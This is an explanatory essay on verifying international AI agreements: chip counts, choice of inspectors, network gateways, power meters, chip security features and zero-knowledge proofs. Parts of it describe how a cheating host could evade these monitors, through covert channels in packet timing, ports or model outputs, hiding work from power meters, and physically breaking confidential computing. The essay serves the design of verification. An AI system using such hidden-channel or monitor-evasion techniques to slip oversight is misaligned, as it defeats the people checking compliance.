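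The same reasoning applies to general-purpose data centers. If the 1,000 racks share a building with servers that belong to banks and hospitals, the host has many more labels to cover and a legitimate reason to close some rooms. The host has few such reasons if the building is used only for declared AI work.

Armed forces will also want AI chips, and if an agreement exempts their sites, a cheating host can move its chips or its forbidden training run there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have states accept continuous on-site checks of chip use at their declared clusters. For more sensitive facilities, it suggests more automated checks, tighter security and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which seems safer than exempting those facilities.

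*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes gathering AI chips into a few data centers, so that there are fewer sites to monitor. That conflicts with spreading chips out, which the United Arab Emirates came to favor after the Iranian strikes. A host that fears bombing more than spying may reasonably prefer many sites, even if that means more visits.

### Who should carry out the visit?

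| Inspector | Credibility to the rival | Danger to the host |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival nationals** | Highest, because they report to their own government | Highest, though the host knows whom it is guarding against |
| **Neutral agency** | Fairly high if the rival trusts its staff and methods | Moderate, because staff may have hidden loyalties |
| **Domestic regulator** | Low | Lowest, even with deep access |
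| **Joint team** | High if the rival's members see every check | Nearly as high as with rival nationals, but fewer of them come |

Past treaties suggest that the choice of inspector depends heavily on the number of parties. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements agreed between 1959 and 2015. The states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 agreements between two states, while international bodies carried out the inspections in almost half of the agreements among more states. These figures show what governments were willing to sign, but they don't measure how well each kind of inspector did the job.

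Chennery and colleagues also found that states inspecting each other tended to get a close look at particular items, while international bodies got broader access to areas. The chip count requires only a close look at 60 racks, so inspectors from a rival state could do it under escort. A search for hidden rooms needs broader access, which a host would probably rather give to a neutral agency.

A neutral agency might struggle to hire inspectors for work more technical than reading serial numbers and spotting forged labels. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Inspectors who could understand a training record could earn far more at one of the host's competitors, and might take what they had learned with them.

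In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with domestic regulators, which would collect usage reports from large data centers and eventually inspect them. An international agency would later monitor the national systems and try out its own inspections. Domestic inspections would let a host discover what its covers fail to hide before foreign inspectors see it.

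In a joint team, the rival's inspector could choose the racks and read the serial numbers. A neutral inspector would look behind any cover the host refused to lift for the rival, and report only whether the rack matched the host's declaration. This would protect the host's secrets from the rival without excluding any racks from the sample. But a cheating host would use those covers to hide that chips were missing, so the rival would have to rely on the neutral inspector for the racks it had most reason to doubt.

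## Can monitoring devices show compliance without revealing secrets?

Inspectors who count chips can't tell what the chips compute, and a host can stop a forbidden training run before a visit. A rival that wants to know how a host uses a cluster therefore needs devices that monitor it continuously, and those devices would handle the data the host most wants to protect. Baker argued in 2023 that chip users' secrecy concerns would be "largely addressed" if engineers developed private and secure ways to check chips. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that might do this using simple monitoring hardware in data centers and a trusted cluster, a small facility secured by both sides where computers can examine secret data without showing it to anyone.

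### Committing to data without showing it

Most of these designs rely on cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A hash is often 256 bits long, however long the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a host's model answers a customer's question on March 1, and the host gives the inspector a fingerprint of the question and answer. The inspector can't read either, but the host can no longer change them without being caught. On March 20 the inspector challenges that fingerprint, and the host has to enter the original text into the trusted cluster. The cluster recomputes the fingerprint and re-runs the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer. The inspector learns only whether both checks succeeded. After enough successful checks, the rival has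 reason to trust the records and can base its compute accounting on them.

Each fingerprint has to cover enough text to make that text hard to guess. If each one covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an inspector could compute all 200,000 fingerprints in advance and use them to work out the host's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess up to about seven tokens of sensible text in a month. They recommend covering at least ten tokens with each fingerprint, which is easy to do.

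The host could still have lied on March 1, so the fingerprint should come from the data that crosses the cluster's cables, not from a log the host wrote.

### How the gateway works

The 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues does this with a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The gateway captures all traffic in both directions, normally at a point where the host has already decrypted it.
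2. It removes places where someone could hide a message. For example, a computer that opens a connection can choose its port number, and choosing between two numbers sends one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry less information.
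3. A processor computes fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector, over a separate optical fiber.
4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fiber and contains no electronics, gives the host a copy of everything on that fiber. The host computes the fingerprints itself and checks that they match.

Neither side can choose the random numbers in step 2, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Instead, each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. In step 4, the inspector's processor could signal through the timing of the fingerprints, so the fingerprints pass through a timing device that the host controls. Another splitter lets the inspector's side confirm that the host's device has not altered them.

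Both sides therefore have to trust the splitters, which are simple enough to examine, but neither has to trust the other's processors. This avoids much of the difficulty of certifying and authenticating a complicated chip. The inspector might still learn roughly how busy the cluster is from the number of fingerprints.

### Why 3,200 challenges can be enough

The trusted cluster doesn't need to re-run everything. If a host misreports 0.1% of its records and the inspector challenges 3,200 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

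1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 0.96

As with racks, the number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. If every record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% of a 100,000-chip cluster is the work of 100 chips. The same 3,200 challenges would give the inspector only a 27% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.01%, and getting back to 96% would take ten times as many.

The calculation assumes that re-running honest work always gives the same answer. If rounding differences changed the answer for one honest record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms, and an honest host would look like a cheating one. Cankaya and colleagues report that models already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The host would have to record these details. The Machine Intelligence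 Research Institute's *Summary* lists a companion paper by Cankaya on exact re-running without loss of performance, which won a best paper award.

### What the gateway leaves unsolved

Until exact re-running is routine, a host could smuggle information out in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from the results of Rinberg and colleagues that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the host manipulates every answer. Even so, a host could secretly train a forbidden model and send it out through what looks like a chatbot service.

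Other hidden channels carry much less data. A host could pretend that a chip had failed and use the timing of the failure as a signal, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit a day, which is too little to send a model but enough to report whether a secret experiment worked.

The gateway also can't stop a hidden computation whose results never cross the monitored cables. An employee could carry a disk out of the building, or the host could signal by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the facility but don't specify how. Physical monitoring could require guards, cameras and searches, which would bring back some of the exposure the device was meant to avoid. They also leave it to others to find undeclared data centers and to decide which declared work an agreement should allow.

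The host would also have to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, one year of data is estimated at up to 1.26 million terabytes, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data center, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce it. The larger problem may be that the archive would include customers' conversations, some of which the host might otherwise have deleted. A thief could steal these conversations from the host without attacking the inspector.

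The gateway is still a specification. A software simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a single data center link often carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built similar traffic filters that run at that speed. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that his team found possible conflicts with level 5 security, the strictest of RAND's levels, over encrypted traffic, and discussed workarounds. One option in the gateway paper is to fingerprint the traffic while it is still encrypted and have the host store the keys.

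### The trusted cluster as a target

The gateway sends the inspector only fingerprints, but the trusted cluster has to hold the original records and the weights of the model that produced them. A spy who got into the cluster would find many of the host's most valuable secrets in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes computing that both sides trust as "a tall order".

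*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side could supply machines it trusts, so the two sides don't need to trust the same computer. Both sets of machines would redo the work, and the sides would compare results before releasing an answer. This would make it harder for the host to fake a result. But the rival's machines would handle the host's model weights, so the host would presumably insist that those machines never leave the building intact.

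The host can also limit what those machines send out. If each challenge produces only a pass or a fail, 3,200 challenges a month can carry at most 3,200 bits. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 200 million years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256 answers. The host would therefore want to compare every answer with the result from its own machine and stop the process if the rival's machine reported failures the host couldn't explain.

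Limiting a monitoring device to a slow output doesn't protect against a bribed guard or a technician who copies a drive. As with other inspections, the added risk is largest for a host that otherwise guards its weights well.

### Security features inside chips

Some AI chips already include confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and creates a trusted execution environment. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it is running. If these features could withstand attacks by states, the parties might not need a gateway, since every chip could report on itself. Baker and colleagues write that such features offer the most complete view of what a chip does, but that states might have to replace insecure chips.

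In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat several commercial versions of confidential computing by placing inexpensive equipment between a processor and its memory. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks. A company renting computers in a guarded data center may be able to tolerate that risk. Under an inspection agreement, however, the machines sit in the host's own building, so a host that wanted to cheat would have as much time and access as it liked. If it stole a signing key, it could make a false report look genuine.

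A host that relied on the same feature to protect weights inside a trusted cluster would also be at risk, because a rival's technician who got near the machine might extract them. The feature is still worth having as an extra barrier, but neither side can safely rely on it alone.

### Can a power meter reveal hidden computing?

A power meter adds little to the risk of an attack, and software can recognize training from its readings when nobody is trying to disguise the workload. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computing a dishonest host could hide from a perfect meter.

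A meter measures energy, but the energy used per operation varies a lot. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit calculations on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit calculations on more demanding numbers. A host can therefore do its declared work using less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work. The total then looks like that of a host doing only its declared work, with more demanding numbers.

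Kimpson and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the hidden work, as a share of what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared settings. If declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the limit is the smaller of

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26  and  2 × (1 − h)

The expression on the left is the energy limit. An operation in the declared 16-bit format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power. The expression on the right is the time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. It includes a factor of 2 because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than the number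 of declared operations it could have done in the entire period.

The limit assumes that everything goes the cheat's way at once. In a real test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The true maximum for this chip and method therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. A rival that knows more can lower the upper limit:

| What the rival knows, in addition to the rows above | Upper limit on hidden work |
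|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it was never cold | 0.059 |

Re-running helps this much only if the rival knows the chip's clock speed, which inspectors can't yet observe reliably. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1. The last two rows are also assumptions about how the host would cheat, and inspectors can't confirm them with a meter.

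Even 0.059 could be a lot at a large site. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days, it would amount to about 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. This estimate is only an illustration, because the study measured individual A100 chips using their own energy counters and does not extend the result to whole facilities.

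The calculation uses only total energy, so a host could provide one figure per period and keep its training rhythm private. Kimpson and colleagues think that rapid readings, or an antenna that picks up the clock speed, could narrow the limit further, but both would also reveal more about how the host works.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their limits

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host convince an inspector that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a host could commit to a model's weights and then prove that the model reaches a certain score on a public test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a system, in which the host can't swap in other weights or change the architecture it has declared.

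Because the host runs the software itself, these proofs need no foreign equipment near its weights. But producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). One system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single result from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Checking only a sample of results makes this more manageable, since 3,200 such proofs would take 800 hours, or about a day on 34 machines. Frontier models are far larger, so their proofs would take longer.

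Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster method. The host commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, and the inspector checks a few at random. This takes milliseconds, but the inspector sees those values, which reveals something about the model. The method also works best at detecting a host that has substituted a very different model.

A more basic limit applies when a check depends on something outside the computer, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checks are impossible for some computations of this kind, even if the inspector has plenty of time. In the paper's example, a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test in a laboratory. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and invent the results. To catch this, an inspector has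 to ask the laboratory about that particular molecule and so has to learn what it is, which means that a reliable check also exposes an honest company's secret.

The proof treats test results as random, so it may not apply to checks with more structure. If the laboratory signs each result, the company can also get around the proof by proving to the inspector that it holds genuine signed results, without revealing the molecule. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and both sides have to trust it to sign honestly. In an AI agreement, an expert panel that judged whether a secret model was dangerous would be in the same position.

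No proof about declared work can show that the chips did nothing else, so a rival would still need a gateway, a meter or inspectors. The four approaches expose a host in different ways:

| Approach | What the rival could learn | What it adds to the risk of attack | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features inside chips** | Little if they work, almost everything if they fail | Possible hidden functions in every chip | That nobody has tampered with the chip |
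| **Network gateway** | Fingerprints and perhaps traffic volume | A device on the main connection, and a trusted cluster that holds weights | That no results left another way |
| **Power meter** | When the cluster is busy, and more if readings are rapid | Very little | How much hidden work ran |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | That a statement is true, plus whatever the host declares | Very little | That the chips did no other work |

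### How small answers accumulate

A device that gives only yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret if the rival is allowed to keep changing the question, as with the British and Norwegian radiation detector. This matters most for flexible systems that can answer almost any question.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside a trusted execution environment, reads private code or documents, and answers true-or-false questions about them for an outside organization. It could check whether software does what a paper says it does, which is hard to express as a mathematical proof. In the more private version, a small model runs entirely inside the protected environment. The other version sends requests to a stronger outside model, such as GPT or Gemini, for harder reasoning. A host with military secrets would be very unlikely to accept the second version, particularly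 if the outside model belonged to a company in a rival country.

The two sides could agree on the questions in advance and limit how many the inspector may ask. This protects the host, but it also stops the inspector from following up on something suspicious.

Daley cites work on "minimal disclosure" that measured how much information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. He gives no figures for the reduction, and he cautions that this does not establish that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state. But the work shows that engineers can measure leakage, which they would have to do under his filterability requirement.

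### What engineers still have to build

Supporters of these devices can reply that no single device has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Anyone cheating would have to get past every layer in use. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but these answers may fail against a capable opponent.

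Many of the parts are also ordinary products. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the German stock exchange uses dozens of programmable network taps to record trades precisely, in an industry where some traders try to hide what they do. A single server, a gateway and a small checking computer would be enough for a realistic demonstration, which they expect to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. This is good evidence that the gateway is affordable, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because a dishonest trader has far fewer resources than an intelligence agency.

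The list of unfinished work that Baker and colleagues published in 2025 is long:

| Approach | Work still needed |
|---|---|
| **Features inside chips** | Ways to identify disguised work and to compare a finished chip with its design; open, well-tested security designs that leading chip makers adopt |
| **Network taps** | Ways to confirm from traffic between chips that a cluster ran only its declared work; suitable taps; trusted clusters |
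| **Power and other sensors** | Tests for code and data made to fool a partial re-run; predictions of how much power a job should use; suitable sensors; tamper-proof server enclosures |
| **All of these** | Funding, pilot programs and testing by teams that try to defeat the devices |

They judged that states could probably get around the technical layers until this work made substantial progress. The 2026 studies have advanced parts of it. The gateway is a fairly complete design for tapping a cluster's outside connections, but not the traffic between its chips. The power study answered one of the questions about sensors, and its findings weigh against relying on a meter alone.

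Even good devices would not end the trade-off as long as a trusted cluster holds real weights and someone has to guard the building. Baker's "largely addressed" still seems a reasonable forecast of what the devices could achieve, but nobody has yet built a full system and attacked it to test that forecast.

Joint trials could begin before any agreement exists. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so he suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises, to measure what each device detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning.
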